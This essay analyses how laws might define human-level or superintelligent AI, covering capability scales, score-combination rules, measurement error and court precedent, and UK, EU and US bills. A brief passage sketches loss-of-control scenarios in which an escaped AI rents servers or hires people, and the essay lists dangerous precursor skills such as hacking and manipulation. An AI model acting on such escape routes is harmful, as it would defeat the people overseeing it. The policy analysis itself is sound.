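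The thresholds also fit poorly with the Act's guidance. Under one of its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. The 11-billion-parameter LLaMA model fits that description, but it would fail at every threshold from 3.0 up. A regulator who adopted one of these thresholds would therefore narrow the category of general models.

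### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises its member countries on economic policy, published a set of AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They cover nine abilities:

- vision
- handling objects
- robotic intelligence
- language
- dealing with other people
- creativity
- solving problems
- learning, remembering and knowing things
- critical thinking, including about one's own thoughts

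Each ability has a five-level scale, with full human equivalence at the top. Short descriptions explain what a system at each level can do "accurately and consistently". This standard is stricter than ADeLe's 50 percent and closer to the 90 percent standard that cut the invented system's score from 4 to 1.8.

The OECD relies on expert judgment, informed by published test results. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The first ratings put AI between levels 2 and 3 across the scales, but they date from November 2024 and are a poor guide to current systems. The OECD released the indicators as a trial version and planned a full one after collecting feedback and developing a regular procedure for updates.

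A law could define human-level AI as level 5 on most of the OECD's nine scales. The scales cover physical and social abilities that ADeLe's text questions mostly miss, and a judge could read the descriptions without any statistics. But the OECD designed the scales to inform policy on education and work, and its ratings describe the state of AI as a whole, while a regulator has to classify a particular system, perhaps within weeks of its release. The company could also find experts who read the same evidence differently.

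### How closely raters agree

ADeLe's ratings are easier to check because anybody can apply the same rubrics to the same questions. Zhou and colleagues had three people rate each of 900 questions. The raters discussed any question on which they were two or more levels apart, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Their agreement before the discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

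However, raters can score high on that index even if they often differ by one level. The index compares the variance of the ratings with the variance of random choices among the six levels, which is 35/12, or about 2.9. If two raters differ by exactly one level on every question, the variance is 0.5, and they still score 1 − 0.5/2.9, or 0.83. In the European illustration, raising the threshold by one level, from 3.5 to 4.5, cuts the number of general-purpose models from eight to one.

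The five human raters also wrote the paper, so they may agree more closely than outsiders would. They had trouble rating questions beyond their expertise and couldn't always explain their ratings afterward. GPT-4o may have had similar trouble, since it answered 29 percent of the questions wrong. Ratings from another large model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed slightly less with the human ratings, at 0.83, and those from a small LLaMA model reached 0.74. A regulator using the method would have to name the rating model in the standard and keep a copy, because a new rater could shift the scores of systems that hadn't changed.

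### Tying a level back to people

Zhou and colleagues tried to give each level the same meaning on every scale by linking it to the share of people who could solve a question at that level. For the knowledge scales, they pictured the levels running roughly from elementary school to graduate education. This led to a rule of thumb that about one person in 10<sup>l − 1</sup> can solve a question at level l, such as one in 10 at level 2 and one in 100 at level 3. They haven't tested this on people and leave proper calibration to future work.

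Burden and colleagues instead put level 3 at one person in 1,000, which makes success at every level ten times as rare. A threshold of 4.0 could therefore refer to questions that one person in 1,000 can solve or that one in 10,000 can.

The Sally-Anne test fits neither version. It is rated level 4, which means hardly anybody should pass it, but most children can by age five. If other ratings for understanding other minds are equally far off, a score of 4 on that scale might be ordinary for an adult.

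The levels probably don't yet correspond to the proportions of people that the rule of thumb assigns to them. Taken literally, the rule would also put human-level AI well in the past. A question that half of all adults can solve belongs at about level 1, so a trigger set at the median adult would be far below the thresholds in the European illustration. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which averages 2.30, would already solve half of the questions that only one person in 20 can. That may be true of some textbook knowledge, but it isn't credible for comprehension and reasoning in general.

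Burden and colleagues propose fixing this by testing people on a few hundred questions per domain. Dozens of answers per question would be enough for the easier ones, but an evaluator would need about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one correct answer to a question that one person in 100,000 can solve. Testing that many people is impractical, so Burden and colleagues would extrapolate from easier questions, or recruit experts and allow for the fact that they aren't typical.

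A trigger based on the median adult requires calibrating only the low levels of the scale, which is the inexpensive part. But ADeLe has few suitable questions at those levels, because its developers were looking for benchmarks that strong models found difficult. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues plot a success curve for knowledge of natural science that includes no level-1 questions. Someone would have to write easy questions before anyone could use the scale to place ordinary people.

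Calibrating the levels would also bring back the problems of human baselines, starting with which people to test. It would also raise the question of measurement invariance, since a question that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. The existing results are mostly reassuring. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions in which one demand was at least as high as all the others, and found that higher ratings went with more failures on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, where people can understand the rubric but its ratings don't track what models find difficult. A spatial reasoning score is therefore hard to interpret, with or without human data.

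### Whether the abilities are still human ones

In ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as separate if many tasks could require a lot of one and little of the other. CHC theory, which comes from human ability testing, instead groups abilities by how people's scores correlate. Because ADeLe's list of abilities doesn't depend on correlations in people or in machines, it can stay the same when a new generation of models has a different pattern of strengths.

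The abilities on the list still come largely from research on people, with some from animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues require every ability to be understandable to humans, since otherwise nobody could write or check a rubric for it. They did drop some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, which they describe in the preprint as not very informative about AI systems. The nine OECD abilities also come from human psychology. A machine could have an important strength or weakness that has no human name, and none of these scales would include it.

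The choice of abilities matters even more when a framework uses only a few. In the European framework, the learning and abstraction domain may largely overlap with the logical reasoning domain, because their demand ratings correlate at more than 0.8 across ADeLe's questions. The framework's four domains also leave out knowing what one knows, the demand whose rating best predicted failures by the OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that other selections would be defensible. A single run through the questions yields scores for all 18 demands, so a regulator would save very little by measuring only four.

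## Combining scores, setting the cut and allowing for error

To decide whether a system is human-level from a capability profile of ten or eighteen scores, a regulator needs a rule for combining the scores and a cut score at which the verdict changes. A compensatory rule lets strengths offset weaknesses, as in a decathlon, where a great sprinter can win despite a poor javelin throw. A conjunctive rule requires a pass in every part, as with a driving license, which requires passing both the written test and the road test. Counting rules such as "most abilities" fall in between, because a system may fail on some abilities but can't offset those failures with very high scores on others.

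### Ten abilities, ten points each

The best-known attempt to reduce a human-style profile to one number is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, including McGrew. The paper counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten domains from CHC theory and scores each out of ten, so the total is a percentage.

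| Domain | Examples of what they test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Long documents, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, Raven's matrices, other people's beliefs, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Recalling and altering lists, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
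| Long-term memory storage | Recalling faces, stories and procedures days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing and generating images, mental rotation, mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting against the clock | 3 | 3 |
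| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of smaller tests, most worth one or two points. A model gets both points for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. On Raven's matrices, it gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and two for the 90th, and the verbal and picture versions are scored separately. For long-term memory, testers introduce a story, a face or a phone number, give the model about 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then ask about the original item in a new session with search tools switched off.

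GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, but its other domain scores don't show that it earned no points for avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, scanning a crowded picture, remembering sounds or adapting to a changed sorting rule. It also failed seven of the ten speed tests, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

Both models are far behind current systems, so 57 percent is a poor guide to where AI stands now. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. Adding a model takes work, because the framework describes tasks instead of supplying a finished test, and people grade many answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores. That is tolerable in a public debate, but a company facing criminal penalties would hire its own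 grader.

The total combines points from tests with different standards, so GPT-5's 57 percent doesn't mean that it outperforms 57 percent of people or can do 57 percent of human tasks. A model earns its speed points by matching the average well-educated adult, but it must reach the 90th percentile for full marks on Raven's matrices. Other pass marks are round numbers, such as 80 percent on each of five visual reasoning benchmarks, with no human score given for comparison.

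Only a total of 100 percent counts as AGI, so a system needs full marks in every domain, and adding up the points amounts to a conjunctive rule. This rule is demanding, since only about one adult in eleven would be above the median on all ten abilities under the assumptions used earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person, not just anyone with a college degree. If a legislature chooses a lower cut, the sum becomes compensatory. At 80 percent, a system could score zero in two domains and still qualify by getting full marks in the other eight.

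If the cut is below 100 percent, the weights matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in machines. GPT-5 averages 97 percent on knowledge, reading and mathematics, and 40 percent on the other seven domains. Those first three domains have 30 percent of the weight. If they had 60 percent, GPT-5's total would be 74, and if they had 15 percent, it would be about 48. Both sets of weights would be defensible, but with a cut at 60, GPT-5 would pass under the first and fail under the second.

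### When one ability is missing

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument against simply adding up the scores. They warn that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the same concern into the arithmetic by using a family of averages called generalized means:

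M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the ability scores, and p determines how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. Lower values of p bring the result closer to the weakest score.

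Take a system that scores 80, 80, 80 and 5 on four abilities. Its arithmetic mean is 245/4, or 61. The product of its scores is 2,560,000, and the fourth root of that is 40. A second system that scores 45 on everything has a mean of 45 under every rule:

| Rule | p | Scores of 80, 80, 80, 5 | Scores of 45, 45, 45, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 61 | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 40 | 45 |
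| Harmonic mean | −1 | 17 | 45 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 5 | 45 |

The uneven system scores higher than the even one under the arithmetic mean but lower under the other three. With a cut at 43, both systems would pass under the arithmetic mean, but only the even one would pass under the geometric mean.

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this index GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. Fourati's domain scores for GPT-5 average 58, one point above the published total. The gap between 58 and 24 comes mostly from GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage.

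GPT-5 has a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, should be zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score, which gives a mean of 16. One billionth would have given 8. The combined index depends much less on the replacement value, but it jumps when a system first scores above zero. If GPT-5 passed a single one-point memory test, such as recalling a story, its arithmetic mean would rise by one point and its combined index would roughly double, to nearly 50. A developer could therefore cross a legal threshold, or stay below it, by adding or removing one small feature.

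Fourati supports the index by noting that its 24 percent is closer than the arithmetic mean's 58 percent to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on it. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 would have scored higher on an easier reasoning test, which would have favored the arithmetic mean.

Fourati argues more convincingly that abilities depend on one another, so a serious gap in one limits what a system can do with the rest. That is plausible for people, but developers can sometimes work around a machine's gaps. For example, they can give a model with no long-term memory a very long document to consult, or let a model that invents facts search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them brittle and expensive. But under a law that covers easily modified systems,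 an evaluator would have to test the system with its workarounds.

The right rule also depends on the purpose of the law. A strict index makes sense for deciding whether a machine can replace a person in a job that uses every ability. But a system with no long-term memory might still be able to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI with such abilities could arrive before AGI. A ban based only on the strict index could miss such a system.

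### Weights from principal components

Statistics can also supply the weights. The EU's AI Act has a category for models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to identify them. Like the European study of generality, it was written for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

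One proposal uses a basket of existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine learning. Principal component analysis of many models' scores gives each benchmark a weight, and a model's index is the weighted sum of its scores. The threshold is the index of a reference model. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration and leaves the real choice to the enforcement authority. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks doesn't have to take the others, which saves effort.

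Suppose four benchmarks have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 70, 50, 70 and 90. (All these numbers are invented.) Its index is 21 + 15 + 14 + 18, or 68. A new model that scores 80, 60, 60 and 80 has an index of 70 and crosses the threshold, although it scores lower than the reference model on two of the four benchmarks. Apart from the initial screening, the rule is compensatory, meaning that high scores on some benchmarks can make up for low scores on others.

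Weights from principal components depend on which benchmarks happen to be in the basket, though they may look more objective than weights chosen by a committee. In the earlier example with two reasoning and two knowledge benchmarks, the first component gives each pair half the weight. Adding a third reasoning benchmark that correlates with the others in the same way raises reasoning's share to 63 percent. Weighting all five benchmarks equally would give it 60 percent, so the method slightly exaggerates the imbalance. The calculation doesn't account for how much reasoning should matter to a regulator. For this reason, Hobbhahn and colleagues want a diverse basket and suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group oversee the selection.

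A benchmark also becomes saturated when most new models score 95 percent or more, and it can then no longer separate them. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point lead over another model could easily be luck. The remaining differences may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the regulator recalculates the weights, a saturated benchmark's weight will tend to fall because its scores no longer correlate with those on the other benchmarks. If the weights stay fixed, the saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every strong model's index, so the ranking of those models depends on the other benchmarks.

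Saturation does little harm while the reference model scores well below the ceiling, because an evaluator can still tell when a new model has passed the reference model. But a threshold fixed at GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would by now probably cover a large share of new models, not just the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold to a current model would put it near the ceiling of the old tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the benchmarks, the reference model and the threshold every six months.

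For the same reason, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The leading model scored only 51 on the new version. A regulator could link the old and new scales by running the reference model on the new tests, if it had kept a working copy of that model.

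### Where to put the cut

A reference model is convenient because anyone with access to it can reproduce the threshold. But it only sets a standard relative to another machine, so someone would also have to test people to show that the standard is human-level.

Exam boards usually rely on expert judgment to set the cut score. In the Angoff method, a panel of judges imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass, and each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's cut score, and the average across judges becomes the official one.

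Suppose three judges consider a 300-task test and arrive at totals of 178, 186 and 200. The cut is their average, 188, which has a standard error of about 6 tasks, so another panel could easily have chosen 178 or 198. With fifteen judges who disagreed to the same extent, the standard error would fall to about 3. But adding judges can't correct a misconception they all share. Picturing a barely competent nurse is already hard, and picturing a barely human-level machine is harder because nobody has much experience of one. Judges could picture a median adult instead, but it would be better to test adults and use their actual median.

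Another approach compares two groups whose status is already known. If qualified accountants average 70 on a test, trainees average 50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10, the two score distributions cross at 60. A cut there would misclassify about 16 percent of each group. An evaluator can't do this with machines, because there is no set of systems that everybody agrees are human-level. The method could still help define the human side of the comparison, for example by finding the score that separates people who can do a job from those who can't.

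### Measurement error near the cut

Wherever the cut is, some systems will land on the wrong side of it by chance. For a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of measurement is

15 × √(1 − 0.95) = 3.4 points.

About 95 percent of scores fall within 6.6 points (1.96 standard errors) of the true score. A system that scores 104 could therefore have a true score of 98 or 110. If the cut is 100, a system with a true score of 100 will pass half the time, and one with a true score of 105.5 will pass 95 percent of the time.

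The cut has its own error if it comes from a sample of people. The median of 100 people on this scale has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Combining the two errors gives √(3.4² + 1.9²), or 3.9, which widens the margin to about 7.6 points.

Reliability figures from human test-takers may not apply to machines, so evaluators have to measure a system's error by testing it repeatedly with different items and prompts. Even if a model gives identical answers every time, its score has measurement error, because a different set of questions could have produced a different score.

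Real rankings of AI systems have similar margins of error. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which tracks a composite capability index, puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, with a range starting at 159.3. A cut at 162 would separate the two models even though the data barely distinguish them.

A conjunctive rule makes this problem much worse. Suppose a system is good enough on ten abilities and has a 95 percent chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it passes all ten with a probability of

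0.95<sup>10</sup> = 0.60.

A qualifying system would fail four times in ten if it had to pass all ten tests. To pass them all 95 percent of the time, it would need a 99.5 percent chance on each, which means true scores about 8.6 points above every cut. The failure rate would be lower if errors on different tests tended to occur together. Allowing one failure would also reduce it, raising the system's chance of passing from 60 to 91 percent.

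A ban that applies to a system with *any* one of ten dangerous abilities has the reverse problem. If each test wrongly flags a harmless system 5 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent tests will flag it 40 percent of the time.

Chance affects averages much less. The mean of ten independent scores, each with a standard error of 3.4 points, has a standard error of 1.1. A regulator who chooses a conjunctive rule to avoid overlooking a weakness therefore needs longer and more reliable tests than one who uses an average.

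### IQ scores and the death penalty

American courts have dealt with measurement error in cases where a few IQ points can determine whether a prisoner can be executed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts the history in her concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disability, but largely left the states to decide how to enforce the ban. Alabama exempts prisoners from execution only if they have an IQ of 70 or below, significant problems in everyday functioning, and signs of both before age 18.

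Florida refused to consider other evidence of disability from prisoners who scored above 70 on an IQ test. One of them, Freddie Hall, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the rule because it treated a score as final when experts would consider other evidence, and because it did not account for the test's margin of error. Hall's repeated scores above 70 did not settle whether he was disabled, because a flawed test can give the same wrong result each time.

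*Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned a prisoner with a score of 74 and an error range of 69 to 79. Because the range reached 70, Texas had to consider his everyday functioning. The state court had dismissed the lower end of the range, reasoning that he was probably depressed and not trying hard. The Supreme Court held that these other sources of error can't narrow a test's error range. An AI developer who blamed a high score on a lucky prompt would make a similar argument in the opposite direction.

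*Hamm v. Smith* raised the question of how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, who was convicted of murder in Alabama, took five tests between 1979 and 2017 and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court narrowly spares intellectually disabled murderer execution*. Alabama suggested several ways of combining such scores:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
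| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |
| Overlap of the three error ranges in Sotomayor's account | 72 to 75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | About 72 |

The composite is lower than the average because scoring badly on five tests is rarer than scoring badly on one. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the average of five scores has a standard deviation of 13.7 instead of 15, so an average of 74.6 is as unusual as a single score of about 72.

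None of these methods puts Smith at 70 or below. A federal district court still found him intellectually disabled, in what it called a "close case", after weighing the error ranges with his school records, expert testimony and everyday functioning. An appeals court upheld the finding. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports that the Court dismissed the state's appeal by five votes to four on May 21, 2026, which leaves the ruling in Smith's favor in place. The Court did not decide how courts should treat multiple scores.

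Sotomayor argues that the Court was right not to impose a formula, partly because experts disagree even about which way the scores err. The main dissent argues that a person's higher scores are the better guide, but a professional association for intellectual disability says that when several scores are all far below average, the true score may be lower still. The dissenters also complain that without more guidance, cases will turn into "battles of experts".

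An AI law could follow *Hall* by treating a score within the error range as a reason to examine other evidence, such as the work a system already does for its users. This would prevent a one-point difference from deciding a case, but developers would find it harder to predict the verdict. The courts had a clear reason to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt, because an execution can't be undone, whereas people disagree about which mistake is worse with AI.

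### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a test puts a system above the legal threshold and its true ability is below it. A miss is the opposite. Suppose the threshold is a true score of 100, and a regulator tests 100 systems with a standard error of 3.4 points. Twenty have a true score of 105, and the other eighty have a true score of 95. The regulator can move the cut score without changing the threshold:

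| Cut score | Expected misses, of 20 | Expected false alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.4 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 102 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best cut is about 101.6. It is above 100 because most of the systems are below the threshold, which creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut is 99, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 96.4. People who agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about the cut, with those who think one unnoticed superintelligence could be catastrophic wanting a low one and those who worry more about banning useful products wanting a high one.

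Better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. If the regulator averages the scores from two independent tests and keeps the cut at 100, expected misses fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and expected false alarms from 5.4 to 1.4. But the rule has to count every attempt. Under a ban, a developer wants a low score, and a system with a true score of 105 has a 7 percent chance of scoring below 100 on any one test. A developer who could test the system ten times and submit only the lowest score would escape the ban about half the time. If the regulator averaged all ten scores, the chance of escaping would be about one in a million.

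## Writing the measurement into a rule

Even with a test battery, a human baseline and a cut score in place, the law still has to specify what happens when a system scores above the cut. The score alone could determine whether the system meets the regulatory threshold, or it could be one piece of evidence among several. This choice determines who has to prove what, and it can matter more than moving the cut by a few points.

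### Four legal roles for a score

| Role of the score | Effect of a score above the cut | Likely subject of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | The duty applies at once | Whether the evaluator ran the test properly |
| Rebuttable presumption | The duty applies unless the developer shows that it shouldn't | Whether this system is an exception |
| One indicator among several | The regulator weighs the score with other facts | How much weight the score deserves |
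| Evidence for an expert panel | The panel reaches its own conclusion | Whether the panel's judgment was reasonable |

S. 2938 uses its compute figure as a sole trigger, so a developer who exceeds it has duties regardless of what the system can do. This is workable because two people counting the operations should get roughly the same number. A human-level score is much less exact, so if it were the sole trigger, a lucky or unlucky result could decide whether a developer has duties.

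The score a regulator needs also depends on the standard of proof. The earlier test had a cut at 100 and a standard error of 3.4 points. If nothing else is known about a system, a score of 104 leaves a 12 percent chance that its true score is below the cut. That is enough for a civil case, where the regulator only has to show that the true score is more likely than not to be above the cut. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which has no official percentage. If a court wanted to be 99 percent sure, the system would have to score about 108.

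A rebuttable presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and controls access to it. That seems fair when the consequence is an audit or a reporting duty, but US law is stricter when the consequence is prison. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a jury instruction can't shift the burden of proof on an element of a crime to the defendant. Under a criminal ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the system met the definition, with the score as part of their evidence.

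### The EU presumption and a private panel

The EU's AI Act combines three of these roles. It places extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in this category. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

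A model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to belong to the category, but the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider it.

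A human-level law could copy this design. Compute would determine which systems are tested, and the test score would then create the presumption. The regulator would also need the power to designate systems that reached human level with less compute.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced contract terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that it had achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The companies didn't say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

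In April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that the payments run through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Under the 2025 terms, the payments would have run until a finding of AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model that September, company president Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI could have led to a very costly dispute.

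Two companies can replace a vague condition with a date because only their own money is at stake. A legislature that wants to ban dangerous systems can't do the same, since nobody knows when such systems will arrive. If the legislature gives the decision to a panel, it should also give the panel a standard to apply. Otherwise the panel's members would have to choose the comparison group, the tasks and the cutoff, and a different panel could choose differently.

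### The UK bill: superintelligence defined by danger

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8, 2026, avoids comparing machines with people at all. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the campaign group drafted it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, under which backbenchers can propose legislation in a brief speech (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, describes the launch). Bills at this stage have a title and a summary, but the bill-tracking website Parallel Parliament warns that their sponsors may not have tabled a full text. The definition that Pinsent Masons quote from Sobel's bill matches the one in ControlAI's earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that it has "capability" where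 the draft has "capabilities". The stated purpose also matches, so the bill seems to follow the draft closely, although other clauses may have changed.

The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A system could meet this definition even if it were worse than most people at most tasks, and one that outperformed everyone at everything would not meet it if the authorities could reliably control it.

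No one can safely test whether a system could defeat an army, so in practice much depends on four "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill with no more than nominal human direction. The home secretary would define the skills in regulations and could add others with Parliament's approval. The draft also bans automated AI research outright, with the same penalties as for building a superintelligent system. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

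Regulations under the draft would require developers to take precautions against "material" improvements in the precursor skills. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. The regulations may specify tests and thresholds, but a result above a threshold is evidence of a material improvement and "not conclusive evidence". A developer could therefore contest such a result with other experts' opinions or better tests.

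Once a court accepts that a developer's work has led to a material improvement, however, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. A developer who ignored that risk when a reasonable person would not have has acted recklessly, which is enough for the main offense. A test score, though only evidence of a material improvement, can therefore lead to the presumption of risk.

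Under the draft, regulators would not have to build a human baseline, but they would still face most of the field's other problems, such as sampling hacking tasks, deciding how much help to give the system and setting thresholds. The draft also bases liability on improvement, with no minimum level of skill. Suppose a developer deliberately trains a small model until its success rate on hacking tasks rises from 2 to 6 percent. An expert could well call that improvement meaningful, even though the model still fails 94 percent of the time. Because the draft counts work designed to improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, this developer might be guilty of the main offense. The draft requires the burden of precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but that limit applies to the regulations, not to the offense.

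Factor analysis may matter here too. The regulations would have to cover abilities that aren't precursor skills themselves but are likely to improve them through "underlying competencies". The strong general factor in AI models' scores suggests that models that improve at mathematics and programming usually improve at hacking as well. If so, the regulations could cover nearly all progress in AI. They would cover much less if the factor mostly reflects release dates.

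The government opposes Sobel's bill, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on November 13, but the official agenda, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), doesn't list it for that day.

### General ability as a stand-in for danger

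The UK bill reflects the main objection to human-level triggers, which is that how general a system is doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A system that can't count the mugs in a photograph may still be excellent at breaking into power grids. A system that matches the median adult at everything may be no more threatening than a median adult, unless someone runs a million copies of it. On this view, a law against dangerous systems should test for danger directly. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, also defines superintelligence by what it could do to national security, human oversight and international stability.

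Supporters of a human-level trigger can reply that it is a proxy for two risks that narrow tests may miss, the replacement of workers and loss of control. A system that does the work of accountants, translators and managers could put millions of people out of a job without having any skill on ControlAI's list, except perhaps acquiring money. A system that escaped its developer might need only ordinary skills, such as renting servers, hiring people or writing a convincing complaint. A system with broad ability might also find a route that regulators haven't thought to list.

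The reply is strongest for labor, where broad ability at human cost is close to what matters. For loss of control, broad ability is a much rougher guide. A general test is also bad at finding rare skills. If one in 1,000 tasks in the task universe involves breaking into a network, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one.

A law could use both kinds of test. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and that the two tests catch overlapping groups (the numbers are invented):

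| A system is covered if it reaches the cut on | Dangerous systems covered, of 10 | Harmless systems covered, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The general test | 7 | 13 |
| The danger tests | 6 | 6 |
| Either | 9 | 17 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

If the law says "either", it misses one dangerous system but covers 17 harmless ones. That might be acceptable if coverage means an inspection, but hardly if it means prison. If the law says "both", it covers few harmless systems but misses most of the dangerous ones. The value of adding a general test depends on how many dangerous systems only that test would catch. That number is three in this example, and nobody has measured it for real systems.

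### Systems already in use

The Sanders-Casar bill takes the "either" approach, and its critics say it goes too far. Del Schlangen argues in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that it would outlaw systems already in use. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

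Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when announcing it that today's models can hack into computers, another listed characteristic, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution. But the word "automate" doesn't require a judgment about degree. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

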